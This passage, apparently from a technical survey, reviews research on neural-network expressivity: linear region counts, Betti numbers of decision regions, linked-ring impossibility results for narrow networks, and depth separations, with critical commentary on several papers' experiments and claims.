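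Recognizing digits may not require many regions, so they also tried tasks where more regions should help. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST with some of the labels replaced by random ones. The theory predicts about 96 regions along a line for such a network, and the trained networks stayed near that number, rising slightly when there were more random labels to memorize. They then had the same architecture memorize random labels for random points in the plane. The theory predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions in this case, whereas folding could produce about 34.7 million. Memorization increased the count only by a small factor, and changing the learning rate or the scale of the starting weights made little difference. With the largest number of points, the network essentially failed to learn.

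Qi and colleagues examined this failure more closely. They trained three layers of 32 neurons on random points with random labels and listed every region that meets the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. All the networks started with about 1,150 regions (fewer than 4,608, probably in part because the count leaves out everything beyond the square). Averaged over five runs, the counts after training were:

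| Training points | Regions after 10,000 passes | Regions after 50,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 41 |

Qi and colleagues call the decline "expressivity saturation". Fitting more random labels takes more regions, but the low counts in the table come from networks that failed at the task, so they don't show that harder tasks need fewer regions. With 10,000 points, the network did not form a useful class boundary. It is unclear whether any weights could have succeeded, since this architecture has only about 2,300 weights and biases. The optimizer also matters. With 5,000 points, plain stochastic gradient descent ended at 962 regions instead of 452, still below the starting value. The effect was milder in three dimensions. After 100 passes, the same architecture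 had 12,209 regions with 10,000 points and 6,163 with 100,000, compared with about 12,657 at the start.

Another of their experiments distinguishes more clearly between what a network can represent and what it learns in training. They trained networks with three equal hidden layers, and up to 192 neurons in total, to reproduce functions of one variable with a known number of linear pieces. A run counted as a success if the error was at most 0.02 everywhere. The smallest network that succeeded had 108 neurons for 4 pieces and 144 for 16 pieces. No network succeeded with 24 or 32 pieces.

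The limit on pieces along a line implies that a network needs at least 2 neurons for 4 pieces and 7 for 32, but the number actually required might be far higher. Three layers of Q neurons are enough to represent any continuous function with Q pieces. The first layer can supply the initial slope and one kink for each later change of slope, the second can add these up, and the third can pass on the result. This comes to 12 neurons for 4 pieces and 72 for 24. The larger networks in the experiment could have represented every one of the 24-piece functions, so their failure came from training.

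### How the regions fit together

Gaines and Bi study how the regions are arranged rather than how many there are. They prove that, for almost all weights and at any width and depth, a region has on average at most 2D neighbours, where D is the number of inputs and neighbours are regions that share a face. With two inputs the bound is four, which is easy to check for a single layer that divides the plane with 60 lines. The other 59 lines cut each line into 60 segments, and every segment has a region on both sides, so the 1,831 regions have on average 2 × 3,600 / 1,831 ≈ 3.9 neighbours. The folding network's two million regions would also have about four neighbours each, so the number of regions can grow exponentially while the average number of neighbours stays small.

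In a network with l layers of at most m neurons each, one can get from any linear region to any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^l faces, whatever the input dimension D. This follows from the limit on pieces along a line, because a straight path between two regions passes through at most (m + 1)^l regions.

These theorems don't include the input data, but in the accompanying experiments, regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than empty ones. The networks were trained on synthetic data and three benchmark data sets. The part of the partition that the data occupy may therefore differ from the rest in ways that an average over the whole space could miss.

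### Restricting the count to a manifold

Tiwari and Konidaris bring the data into the theorem itself by counting boundaries on a manifold M of dimension d. A neuron's input z changes along M only through the part of its gradient that is tangent to M. Tiwari and Konidaris therefore repeat Hanin and Rolnick's calculation with each gradient projected onto the tangent space. They consider the places on M where k neurons switch at once. On a surface, these are curves for k = 1 and isolated points for k = 2. The average amount of this set per unit volume of M is at most

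C(N, k) · (2 · C_grad · C_bias · C_M)^k,

where C_M is a constant meant to capture the geometry of M. A second theorem concerns the distance from a random point of M to the nearest boundary, measured along M. On average it is at least C_{M,κ}/(C_grad · C_bias · C_M · N), where C_{M,κ} depends on the curvature and the dimensions.

Setting k = d gives the density of points where d boundaries meet. For large N, the bound on this density grows like N^d/d!, whereas the count for the whole space grows like N^D/D!, so the exponent falls from D to d. On a curve in the plane, 60 neurons give on the order of 60 pieces, not 1,800. Hanin and Rolnick had already stated this linear count for any fixed curve in a space of any dimension. Tiwari and Konidaris extend it to surfaces and higher-dimensional manifolds, but only as an upper bound, and they say that a matching lower bound remains open.

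To test the dependence on D, they placed a circle in spaces of increasing dimension, in a randomly chosen plane each time, and trained a network with 26 hidden neurons to compute a sine wave around it. The number of linear regions on the circle stayed close to 26 as D grew. This agrees with the theory, but a curve that twisted through many dimensions would have been a harder test. The circle lies in a single plane, where the network is equivalent to one with two inputs and the same 26 neurons.

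### Does the shape of the curve matter?

Tiwari and Konidaris also claim that a manifold's shape affects the count through C_M. They compared the unit circle with a tractrix, the curve (t − tanh t, 1/cosh t) for t between −3 and 3. Networks with hidden layers of 10 and 16 neurons learned a sine wave with the same number of peaks and troughs on each curve. Over 20 runs, the number of regions stayed comparable to 26, the total number of hidden neurons, on both curves, but was higher on the tractrix. They conclude that the tractrix has the larger C_M.

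That explanation cannot be right, because C_M is 1 for both curves by Tiwari and Konidaris's own definition. Their appendix describes the projection by a matrix E whose rows are d perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space. C_M is the largest value over M of the operator norm of E, the greatest factor by which E can stretch a vector. A vector that is already tangent keeps its length and every other vector gets shorter, so the norm is 1 at every point of every manifold. They write that C_M equals 1 for Euclidean space but that they cannot say the same for manifolds. Because it equals 1 for manifolds too, their theorem can be simplified.

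The claim also fails with other matrix norms. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is √d, so it distinguishes a curve from a surface but not one curve from another. The sum of the absolute entries depends on the direction of the tangent, but rotating the axes changes it, and its maximum is √2 for both curves because both run at 45 degrees somewhere. Averaging over gradients that point equally in all directions doesn't help either, because the tangent part then has d/D of the squared length on average, whatever the manifold. The length of the projections of a particular network's gradients, weighted by the density of its biases, can differ between curves. This quantity appears in the exact formula that Tiwari and Konidaris prove first, but it depends on both the network and the curve, so no constant of the curve alone can replace it.

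The curvature in the second theorem has the same problem. Tiwari and Konidaris describe the circle as positively curved and the tractrix as negatively curved. But the theorem uses scalar curvature, which compares the volume of a small ball inside the manifold with that of a flat ball. In any curve, a ball of radius ε is a stretch of length 2ε, so the scalar curvature is zero. (Negative curvature belongs to the surface that a tractrix sweeps out when it rotates about its axis.)

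Several other differences between the two tasks could explain the result. The theorem bounds regions per unit of length, while the published graph shows raw counts. Tiwari and Konidaris matched the ranges of the parameters, 6 for the tractrix and 6.28 for the circle, but the tractrix is only about 4.62 long, so dividing by length would widen the gap between the two tasks. The target function also changes faster along the tractrix, because it has the same number of peaks on a shorter curve. The tractrix also has a sharp cusp at t = 0, where the curve turns back. The target changes very steeply there relative to distance along the curve, and the theorems don't strictly apply because they assume a smooth manifold. The circle has reach τ = 1 and the tractrix has τ = 0, so shape may well have affected the result, though not through C_M.

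### Curves through images of faces

For a more realistic manifold, Tiwari and Konidaris used StyleGAN, a network that generates images from short lists of numbers called latent vectors, trained on a collection of painted faces called MetFaces. They picked two latent vectors, generated 100 images at evenly spaced steps between them, and joined these images into a curve that stays near the manifold of faces. They compared this curve with the straight line in pixel space between the same two end images. They counted regions in a network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 neurons that had learned random labels for the paintings.

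They report that the density of linear regions is significantly lower on the curve than on the straight line, and suggest looking for ways to concentrate regions on the manifold. But the paper doesn't say what it divides the counts by, and that choice could determine the result. The curve joins the same two images as the straight line, so it must be longer. If both crossed the same number of boundaries, the density per unit of length would be lower on the curve just because the curve is longer.

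The raw count on the curve is unlikely to be much lower than on the straight line. The line crosses a first-layer hyperplane only if the two end images lie on opposite sides of it, and then the curve must cross it too. The curve therefore crosses at least as many of the 256 first-layer boundaries as the line does, and only the 64 second-layer neurons could make its total smaller. A markedly lower density on the curve is most likely due to its greater length. The calculation may also be wrong, because the printed formula for the curve, taken literally, covers only a hundredth of each of its 100 pieces. If the code did the same, it would have missed most of the boundaries.

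The experiment used networks that memorized random labels, so even a sound result wouldn't show whether networks trained on real classes place more or fewer regions where the images are.

### Region counts and accuracy

A region count does not use the labels. Suppose a binary classifier with a threshold of 1/2 is right on 98% of new images. Replacing its output f by 1 − f swaps the two classes and leaves every linear region unchanged, but the accuracy falls to 2%. The networks that Hanin and Rolnick trained on MNIST had about one region per neuron along a line whether the labels were correct or partly random, even though fitting the random labels meant memorizing wrong answers.

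A low count of linear regions is not in itself a bad sign. The single neuron that separates two discs has two regions and makes no errors. The network trained on 10,000 random labels was left with 41 regions after training and failed to fit even the training data. Whether a count is too low depends on how often the class changes along paths through the data, as with the spirals.

Hanin and Rolnick suggest from their counts that depth may help more by making networks easier to train than by making them more expressive. Ordinary training doesn't exploit the exponential maximum, at least in the small, fully connected networks they tested. But deep and shallow networks with equal counts can still differ in how useful their functions are, because the same number of regions can be arranged differently. The boundary between two classes runs only through regions where the output crosses the threshold,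 and the count doesn't identify those regions.

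## Holes and links in the data

The Betti numbers of a decision region count its pieces and holes. Unlike the number of linear regions, they depend only on where the network's output crosses the threshold between classes.

### Pieces and holes in a decision region

Bianchini and Scarselli introduced this measure of expressivity in *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers* (2014). They bounded β, the sum of the Betti numbers, for networks whose neurons compute smooth functions such as arctangent or hyperbolic tangent (tanh) instead of ReLU.

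With one hidden layer of h arctangent neurons and D inputs, β grows at most like (D + h)^(D+2), which is polynomial in h for fixed D. In deep networks, β can grow exponentially with depth. For any S-shaped neuron function, some network with l hidden layers of two neurons each has a decision region with at least 2^(l−1) + 1 pieces. With a single input, a decision region is a collection of intervals. One hidden layer of 40 arctangent neurons produces at most 40 intervals, while 20 layers of two neurons can produce at least 524,289.

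Bianchini and Scarselli explain the gain from depth with an example in the plane. The map t(x) = (1 − 2x₁², 1 − 2x₂²) stretches each quarter of the square [−1, 1]² over the whole square. The function g(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂² is positive on one disc. Applying t before g gives a function that is positive on four separate regions, one in each quarter. Applying t twice before g gives 16 regions, and applying it three times gives 64.

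Their upper bounds for deep networks are very loose. For 40 arctangent neurons, the bound contains the factor 2^3160. They could not prove a polynomial bound for tanh networks with one hidden layer, although they believed that the difference from the arctangent is only technical. They also suggested that depth adds complexity without hurting generalization much, because the bounds on VC dimension known to them did not depend on depth. For ReLU networks, however, the VC dimension grows with depth.

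### Rings made by folding

Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove separate bounds on each Betti number for ReLU networks. Their lower bound uses the folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues. The network from the earlier example has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and its first two layers map 10,000 small squares onto one unit square. Neighbouring small squares are mirror images of each other. The third layer computes a function of s = (1 − y₁) + y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the coordinates in the unit square, so s measures the distance from the corner (1, 0). With 20 neurons, this function can zigzag around zero and be negative in nine narrow bands between s = 0 and s = 1/4.

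Each band is a strip that cuts across the corner of the unit square. In the original input, four small squares meet at every copy of that corner, and their strips join into a diamond-shaped ring. There are 50 × 49 = 2,450 copies of the corner inside the input square, each with nine rings around it. Another 100 lie on the edge, each with nine half-rings. The set where the output is negative therefore has 22,950 pieces and 22,050 loops.

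A network with a single hidden layer of 60 neurons has at most 1,831 linear regions, so the set where its output is negative can have at most 1,831 connected pieces and 1,831 holes. Within one linear region, the part where the output is negative is convex, so it belongs to a single piece. The part where the output is positive is also convex, so it lies in at most one hole.

With more inputs, Ergen and Grillo construct hollow shells of every dimension, and all the Betti numbers grow exponentially with depth. For D inputs and l hidden layers of n₁, …, n_l neurons, their upper bound on the number of pieces grows like (n₁ ⋯ n_l)^D, and the exponent is D² for some of the other Betti numbers. At fixed depth these bounds are polynomial in the width, which proves the exponential gap between deep and shallow networks. The bounds hardly limit anything for images, since D² is 614,656 even at 28 by 28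 pixels.

As with linear regions, small changes to the weights do not reduce the number of holes, but noise as large as Hanin and Rolnick tested would probably destroy most of the folds. Ergen and Grillo do not determine how the Betti numbers are distributed over the possible weights.

### Holes that a network creates

Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, asks what Betti numbers the set of outputs can have if the inputs fill a set without holes. His building block is the hat function max(0, 1 − |x − a|), which peaks at a and is zero more than one unit away. Two hats, with peaks at 1/2 and −1/2, give the first and second coordinates of the output. As x runs from −3/2 to 3/2, the output moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then diagonally to (1, 0), and back to (0, 0). With four hidden neurons and two output neurons, the network has bent an interval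 into the outline of a triangle, which has one loop.

With d + 1 hats in d dimensions, the output has the Betti numbers of a d-dimensional sphere, and the hidden layer needs at most 3d + 2 neurons. Copies of the network placed side by side can produce any Betti numbers with β₀ = 1. That method takes many neurons, but some shapes need far fewer. For example, N separate copies of the interval network, each with its own input, produce an N-dimensional torus with 7N neurons, including the N inputs. The Betti numbers of this torus add up to 2^N.

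Beshkov conjectures that the smallest hidden layer that is enough for a sphere has d + 1 neurons. The conjectured formula, which the AI model Claude proposed, passed numerical tests for d = 2 and d = 3. For d = 1, one can check by hand that the formula traces the same triangle with two hidden neurons instead of four.

These results matter most for tasks such as regression or generating data, where the output may need a complicated shape. A classifier usually has the opposite task of bringing a complicated class to one side of a threshold. Beshkov also notes that training may not find the weights he constructs.

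### Training on data with known holes

In *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*, Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018) tested how holes in the data affect training. They drew 5,000 points per data set from mixtures of discs and circles in the plane, with up to 30 pieces and 30 loops. They trained ReLU networks with one to six layers and between 1 and 500 neurons in the first layer, starting each architecture from 100 random sets of weights.

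Training was generally slower on data with more holes, and a wider first layer sped it up. Below a certain width, even the best run failed. For example, three-layer networks did not converge on data with two pieces and one loop unless the first layer had at least four neurons. A network with one hidden layer of 12 neurons could pick out two discs, but not two discs and two rings.

Guss and Salakhutdinov treat these thresholds as limits on what the networks can express, although the experiments only show what training found. Twelve neurons can divide the plane into 79 regions, so a region count does not rule out four pieces with two holes. The difference between what networks can express and what training finds is clearest for loops. The folding network has 22,050 loops with only three hidden layers, but Guss and Salakhutdinov inferred that the maximum number approaches 2, the number of inputs,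 as depth grows, because their trained networks rarely produced decision regions with loops.

They also conjectured that the largest possible number of pieces grows at least like h^l for l layers with h neurons in the first layer, and Ergen and Grillo have since proved this. Guss and Salakhutdinov used the conjecture to derive a minimum width for data with a given number of pieces, but this doesn't follow, because the conjecture only implies that a certain width is enough. A narrower network might also be enough.

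### When a hole matters

Guss and Salakhutdinov prove a theorem that seems to connect the holes in the data directly to the network. If no network with a given architecture has a decision region with the same Betti numbers as the positive class, then every network with that architecture misclassifies some points. The proof assumes that every point of the space belongs to one of the two classes, so a perfect decision region must equal the positive class.

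Real classes probably leave most of the space empty, so the decision region can be much simpler than the class. Suppose the positive class consists of 30 rings in the left half of the plane, and all the negative points lie in the right half. The rings have β = 60, yet a single neuron classifies everything correctly. Beshkov makes the same point with two tori on opposite sides of a plane. So even when a large β appears in a bound on sufficient network size, as in the theorem of Yao and colleagues, a small network may be enough.

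A hole in one class affects the classifier only if points of the other class keep the decision region from filling it. If a ring of positive points in the plane surrounds a negative point, any connected decision region that contains the ring and excludes the point must have a hole. In three dimensions the region doesn't need a hole, because it can be a bowl that has the ring as its rim and passes underneath the point.

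### Betti numbers from layer to layer

Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, looked inside trained networks. They followed one class through the layers and estimated its Betti numbers after each. Their three synthetic data sets have known Betti numbers, given here as (β₀, β₁) in the plane and (β₀, β₁, β₂) in space:

| Data set | Class a | Class b | Training points |
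|---|---|---|---|
| D-I, in the plane | 9 discs: (9, 0) | a large disc with 9 holes, which contain the discs: (1, 9) | 7,800 |
| D-II, in space | 9 solid rings: (9, 9, 0) | 9 solid rings, each linked with a ring of class a: (9, 9, 0) | 45,000 |
| D-III, in space | 9 hollow spheres: (9, 0, 9) | 9 larger spheres around them and 9 balls inside them: (18, 0, 9) | 37,800 |

The networks had four to ten layers, mostly with 15 to 50 neurons each, and used ReLU, tanh or leaky ReLU (which outputs 0.2x instead of zero for negative x). Naitzat and colleagues trained about 30 networks of each kind until the networks classified all the training points correctly and misclassified only about 0.01% of new points.

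The Betti numbers of class a fell in every experiment, and nearly always reached those of a single piece without holes. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh. The loops in the linked rings of D-II lasted through more layers than any other feature. In networks with fewer layers, most of the drop happened in the last layers, and fewer training runs succeeded.

Naitzat and colleagues conclude that networks work by simplifying the topology of the data, and that this explains the advantages of both depth and ReLU. However, each class had to end up as one tight cluster because training pushed its outputs towards a single value, so only how the topology changes across the hidden layers is informative.

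A more serious difficulty for the explanation for ReLU is that the measured Betti numbers also fell with tanh. ReLU can remove a hole by sending many points to the same place, but tanh keeps different points apart, so a tanh layer with a one-to-one weight matrix cannot change any Betti numbers. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the fall with tanh to rounding in the computer, but a hole can also seem to vanish because a layer has squeezed it until it is too small to detect.

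Beshkov's earlier paper, *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025), supports that second explanation. It reproduces the rapid fall in Betti numbers on smaller versions of the same data sets, but finds that true topological changes happen much more gradually. The early layers seem mainly to twist the classes until they look simpler. These changes in geometry, rather than the loss of holes, may help the network to classify.

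### The choice of scale

The measurements depend on scale because a finite set of points has no holes of its own. To find holes, Naitzat and colleagues join points that lie within a chosen distance of each other (the scale) and fill in every triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional cell whose corners are all joined. As the scale increases, the separate points merge into a single piece. Persistent homology, the standard method, varies the scale and records where each hole appears and disappears. Researchers usually take the holes that last over the widest range of scales to be real.

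Naitzat and colleagues knew the correct Betti numbers of the synthetic data, chose a scale that reproduced them at the input, and kept that scale for all layers. To reduce distortion, they measured the distance between two points by the number of steps from neighbour to neighbour needed to connect them, which uniform stretching does not change.

With real data nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Naitzat and colleagues trained networks with ten layers of ten neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from other digits in MNIST, after reducing the images to 50 coordinates. These are their estimates of β for the zeros (without holes of dimension higher than β₂ counts):

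| Neuron function | Scale | Input | After layer 5 | After layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 145 | 9 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 16 | 1 |
| leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| leaky ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 6 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the smallest scale the decline is steep, but most of the 525 pieces and holes probably come from gaps between sampled images. At the largest scale the zeros start as a single piece without holes, which can't be simplified further, and the tanh network ends with a higher β. The table shows that the networks pull the zeros together, and that ReLU does so sooner, but not that handwritten zeros have a complicated topology.

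Naitzat and colleagues found similar declines in data on pulsars, banknotes and faulty motors. The data for genuine banknotes ended as one piece in the ReLU network and two in the tanh network. Fixed scales are still in use. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) applies the same approach to another type of network and also computes the Betti numbers of MNIST zeros at one scale.

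### How many samples, and how much noise

Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger proved a guarantee for clean samples in 2008. If every point of a manifold with reach τ is within ε/2 of a sample, and ε is less than √(3/5)·τ, then the union of the balls of radius ε around the samples has the same Betti numbers as the manifold. (Naitzat and colleagues also put τ under the root, which can't be right because both sides have to be lengths.) For a circle of radius 1, nine evenly spaced points are enough.

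The number of samples required grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension d. For a manifold with d = 10, volume 1 and reach 0.1, the condition requires roughly 5 × 10¹³ samples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer samples may be enough, though the theorem would not guarantee the answer.

Noise in many coordinates can also hide a real loop. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) demonstrates this with points on a circle. Gaussian noise in two coordinates partly fills the circle, because some points land in the middle. When the circle is in 50 dimensions and every coordinate is noisy, the true loop can't be distinguished from spurious ones.

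Noise makes near and far points harder to tell apart as the number of dimensions grows. If the noise in each of D coordinates has standard deviation σ, it adds 2Dσ² on average to the squared distance between two points. For a circle of radius 1 with σ = 0.25, neighbouring points in two dimensions are typically about 0.5 apart and opposite points about 2.1. In 50 dimensions the distances are about 2.5 and 3.2, and random variation makes even this difference harder to detect. The paper recommends distances that take account of the many paths through the data between two points, because they are less sensitive to this kind of noise.

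Researchers often reduce the number of coordinates first to save computation, but this can change the Betti numbers. A circle seen edge-on looks like a line segment, and a helix seen along its axis looks like a circle. Guss and Salakhutdinov reduced CIFAR-10 from 3,072 coordinates to three and examined 1,000 images of cars. Even then, the calculation required more than 20 million cells. They found several loops, one of them long-lasting, and suggested that these come from cars photographed at different angles. That is plausible, but the reduction could also have created the loops.

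### Two linked rings

Even perfectly known Betti numbers leave out how two classes lie relative to each other. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, study this with two rings in three-dimensional space:

- Ring X consists of the points (cos t, sin t, 0).
- Ring Y consists of the points (1 + cos s, 0, sin s).

Ring Y passes through the disc inside X once, at the origin, so the rings are joined like two links of a chain. Moving Y ten units to the side unlinks them. The linked and unlinked pairs both have β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 2, and every ring is a perfect circle, so measuring the rings one at a time cannot distinguish the pairs.

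The linking number distinguishes the linked pair of rings from the separated pair. It counts how often one ring passes through a disc bounded by the other, with opposite signs for the two directions. The linked pair has linking number 1 or −1, depending on the directions chosen along the rings, and the separated pair has 0. The number is always an integer, so it cannot change while the rings bend or move without touching. Two rings on opposite sides of a plane have linking number 0, because each can shrink to a point on its own side without meeting the other. The linked rings therefore cannot be moved to opposite sides of a plane without passing through each other.

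A fourth coordinate w makes the linked rings easy to separate. Suppose w starts at 0 on both rings and rises steadily to 1 on all of Y. The rings never touch, because they start out disjoint and differ in w as soon as Y moves. At the end, the hyperplane w = 1/2 separates them.

### What a narrow network cannot undo

Ren and Lim prove that no ReLU network whose layers all have width 3 can classify the linked rings perfectly, however deep it is. A final threshold on a weighted sum works only if a plane separates the two rings after the last hidden layer, so some layer would have to unlink them. The proof goes through the operations one by one:

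1. An invertible weight matrix moves and stretches the whole space, which can only change the sign of the linking number.
2. Applying ReLU gradually, one coordinate at a time, preserves the order of the values in that coordinate. Two points that are different at the end never meet on the way, so the linking number stays the same.
3. A weight matrix that is not invertible flattens the space onto a plane or less, where linked rings must cross. Points of both classes then coincide, and no later layer can tell them apart.

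The argument works for any neuron function that never changes direction, including tanh. By this measure ReLU has no advantage over tanh, although it can fill in holes that tanh cannot. (Networks no wider than their input also have trouble enclosing a region, even without links.)

The obstacle is width and not size. The function

F = 1 + 2|z| − 2|y| − 2|x| + 4max(0, x − 1)

is at most −1 everywhere on X and at least 1 everywhere on Y. An absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so one hidden layer of seven neurons classifies the rings perfectly, while a million layers of three neurons cannot.

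Absolute values also work in networks of width 3, because they fold the space. A network with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can compute |x| as x + 2max(0, −x). Other activation functions, such as GELU, dip slightly before they rise, so they can fold the space without skip connections.

Ren and Lim trained networks of width 3 on 6,000 points from two linked, slightly thickened rings, with 30 random starts at each depth. Plain ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8% accuracy on held-out points. The best GELU runs reached 100% at depths between 5 and 12, and the best runs with skip connections did so at every depth from 3 to 8.

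The theorem explains only part of this. It rules out perfect accuracy but permits any value below it, and a classifier can be wrong only in a small area where the rings pass through each other. In a similar experiment with two linked spheres in five dimensions, the best plain ReLU network of width 5 reached 98.6%. The average accuracy of the plain networks on the rings fell from 84.3% with 3 layers to 50.3% with 20. Extra layers can pass the data on unchanged, so this decline must come from training. With 50 pairs of linked spheres, skip connections hardly helped, even though networks with them can fold the data. The best run reached 80.9% with skip connections and 80.2% without them.

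### Links between classes of images

To look for links in real data, Ren and Lim reduced each CIFAR-10 image to three coordinates and searched for linked loops between classes. They found links between deer and dogs in 10 of 11 repetitions, and between frogs and ships in 2 of 11. They then trained eight-layer convolutional networks without skip connections on both pairs. For deer and dogs, the best network that could fold was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best one that could not. For frogs and ships, the difference was 0.1 points.

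Ren and Lim call this evidence suggestive and correlational. Deer and dogs are harder to tell apart than frogs and ships (about 10% errors versus about 2%), which leaves more room for any difference between neuron functions to appear. Loops that are linked in three coordinates may also be far apart in the other 3,069.

In the full pixel space, links of this kind are unlikely to matter. Two manifolds of dimensions m and n can have a linking number only if m + n + 1 equals the number of coordinates, so for CIFAR-10 the dimensions of the two classes must add up to 3,071. If they add up to less, one class can always be moved away in a straight line, in some direction, without touching the other. The manifold hypothesis implies that the dimensions of image classes are far too low to reach that total. Links could still arise inside a network, where a narrow layer maps the classes to a few coordinates.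 Ren and Lim point out that even wide models contain such layers, and recommend skip connections or neuron functions that can fold around them.

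## Where limits on expressivity do decide the outcome

If no choice of weights lets a network compute the function needed to classify the data, then no optimizer, starting point or amount of training data will help. Ren and Lim's theorem on linked rings is an impossibility result of this kind. Many other results in capacity theory concern what a network could compute with some choice of weights, which training may never find.

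### A disc inside a ring

Suppose class 1 fills a disc of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 fills the ring between radius 3 and radius 4. A perfect classifier needs a boundary that encloses the disc. In *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, Johnson (2018) proves that a network no wider than its input cannot produce such a boundary at any depth.

The theorem is about level sets, the sets of inputs on which the output has one particular value. Take a network with n ≥ 2 inputs, at most n neurons in each hidden layer, and connections only from one layer to the next. Every connected piece of every level set then runs off to infinity, and the network cannot approximate a function that has a bounded piece. This holds for ReLU, for S-shaped neurons, and for any other uniformly continuous neuron function that one-to-one functions can approximate uniformly. The proof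 has three steps:

1. A tiny change to the weights makes every weight matrix invertible, and a tiny change to the neuron function makes it one-to-one. On any bounded region, the output hardly changes.
2. The hidden layers together now map the input space one-to-one onto an open set. The output depends only on a weighted sum of the last layer, so each level set corresponds to a flat slice through that open set. A bounded piece of a level set would correspond to a piece of the slice that contains its own edge, but an open set contains none of its edge. Every piece is therefore unbounded.
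3. Functions with this property can only approximate other functions with the same property, so the conclusion carries over to the original network.

The result for the disc follows. If the output at the centre is above 1/2, the piece of the level set through the centre runs to infinity, so it must cross the ring. The output is still above 1/2 where it crosses, so the network misclassifies that point and a small area around it.

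The theorem doesn't say how large that area must be. Johnson trained a network with six hidden layers of two neurons on such data. Its boundary curved most of the way around the disc but left a narrow neck open through the ring. A network with a single hidden layer of three neurons closed the loop easily. (He compared pictures of the boundaries, not accuracies.)

One extra neuron is enough because three lines can form a triangle. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The function

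1 − max(0, n₁·x − 1) − max(0, n₂·x − 1) − max(0, n₃·x − 1)

equals 1 on the disc and is below 0.1 everywhere on the ring.

A gap in the ring also removes the obstacle. If the ring lacks its right-hand quarter, two neurons can separate the classes with a wedge. The wedge has its corner at (−2.5, 0), and its two sides touch the disc, one above and one below, then leave through the gap. A narrower gap may require more layers, but the theorem no longer rules out a perfect classifier.

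Finite training sets always have gaps between their points, and Johnson notes that any function on a discrete set of points extends to one that satisfies his constraint. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. It was narrower than its input, so Johnson's theorem applies to it, yet it fitted random labels perfectly.

### When data can enclose other data

A class can enclose part of a D-dimensional space only if the class has dimension at least D − 1. The concentric spheres that Nagarajan and Kolter used meet this condition because they have dimension 999 in a 1,000-dimensional space. No plain network with layers of at most 1,000 neurons can classify both complete spheres perfectly, though Nagarajan and Kolter's own network was much wider. In pixel space, classes of natural images probably have far too few dimensions to enclose anything, just as they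 have too few to be linked.

*A Differential Topological View of Challenges in Learning with Feedforward Neural Networks* (Shen, 2018) makes a similar objection to a theorem of Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, which states that the decision regions of narrow networks are connected. The theorem concerns the whole input space, but real tasks involve only a subset of it. A connected decision region can contain a class made of two separate clusters if it can join them through space that holds no data. Shen also shows that any continuous function on a d-dimensional manifold can be approximated by an embedding (a smooth map that keeps different points apart) into more than 2d coordinates, followed by a linear map. For d = 10, 21 coordinates are enough, whatever D is, though the proof doesn't construct a network that computes the embedding.

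Changing the architecture can also remove the limit. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) proves that the positive region of a plain ReLU network no wider than its input has either zero or infinite volume. It also proves that with skip connections, one neuron per hidden layer is enough for universal approximation. So the theorem on narrow networks matters in practice only for plain architectures, and only when one class surrounds another in every direction. As with links, this arrangement is most likely to occur after a narrow layer inside a network.

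### Functions that need depth

Other impossibility results concern depth. They give functions that a deep network computes with few neurons but a shallow one can compute only with exponentially many. (Depth brings a similar gain in the number of holes in a decision region.) Telgarsky's example repeats the function

T(x) = 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each repetition doubles the number of teeth.

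If the 1,048,576 points 0, 1/2²⁰, 2/2²⁰, …, 1 − 1/2²⁰ are labelled alternately 0 and 1, a network with twenty layers of two neurons each can output the exact label at every point by applying T twenty times in succession. By the same count as for the spirals, a network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,048,574 neurons to do this. With 1,000 neurons, its prediction can switch between the classes at most 1,001 times. Between switches it predicts a single class, which is wrong for about half the points, so its accuracy is at most 50.05%.

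For such data, the limit on shallow networks is decisive because no training method can get around it. Training a deep network may still fail.

### Fractals with coarse and fine detail

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied that question with fractals. The simplest is the Cantor set. Its construction removes the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n rounds, 2ⁿ intervals of length 3⁻ⁿ remain. Positive examples lie in these intervals and negative examples in the gaps.

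In general, each round replaces a D-dimensional cube with r smaller copies. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz assume that the copies stay inside the cube and some distance apart, and that positive examples keep a margin from the edge of the set. A ReLU network of width 5Dr and depth 2n + 1 can then classify every example correctly, because its layers fold the copies on top of one another. A network of depth t that classifies every point outside the margin correctly needs width at least (D/e)·r^(n/(tD)), which is exponential in n if the network is shallow.

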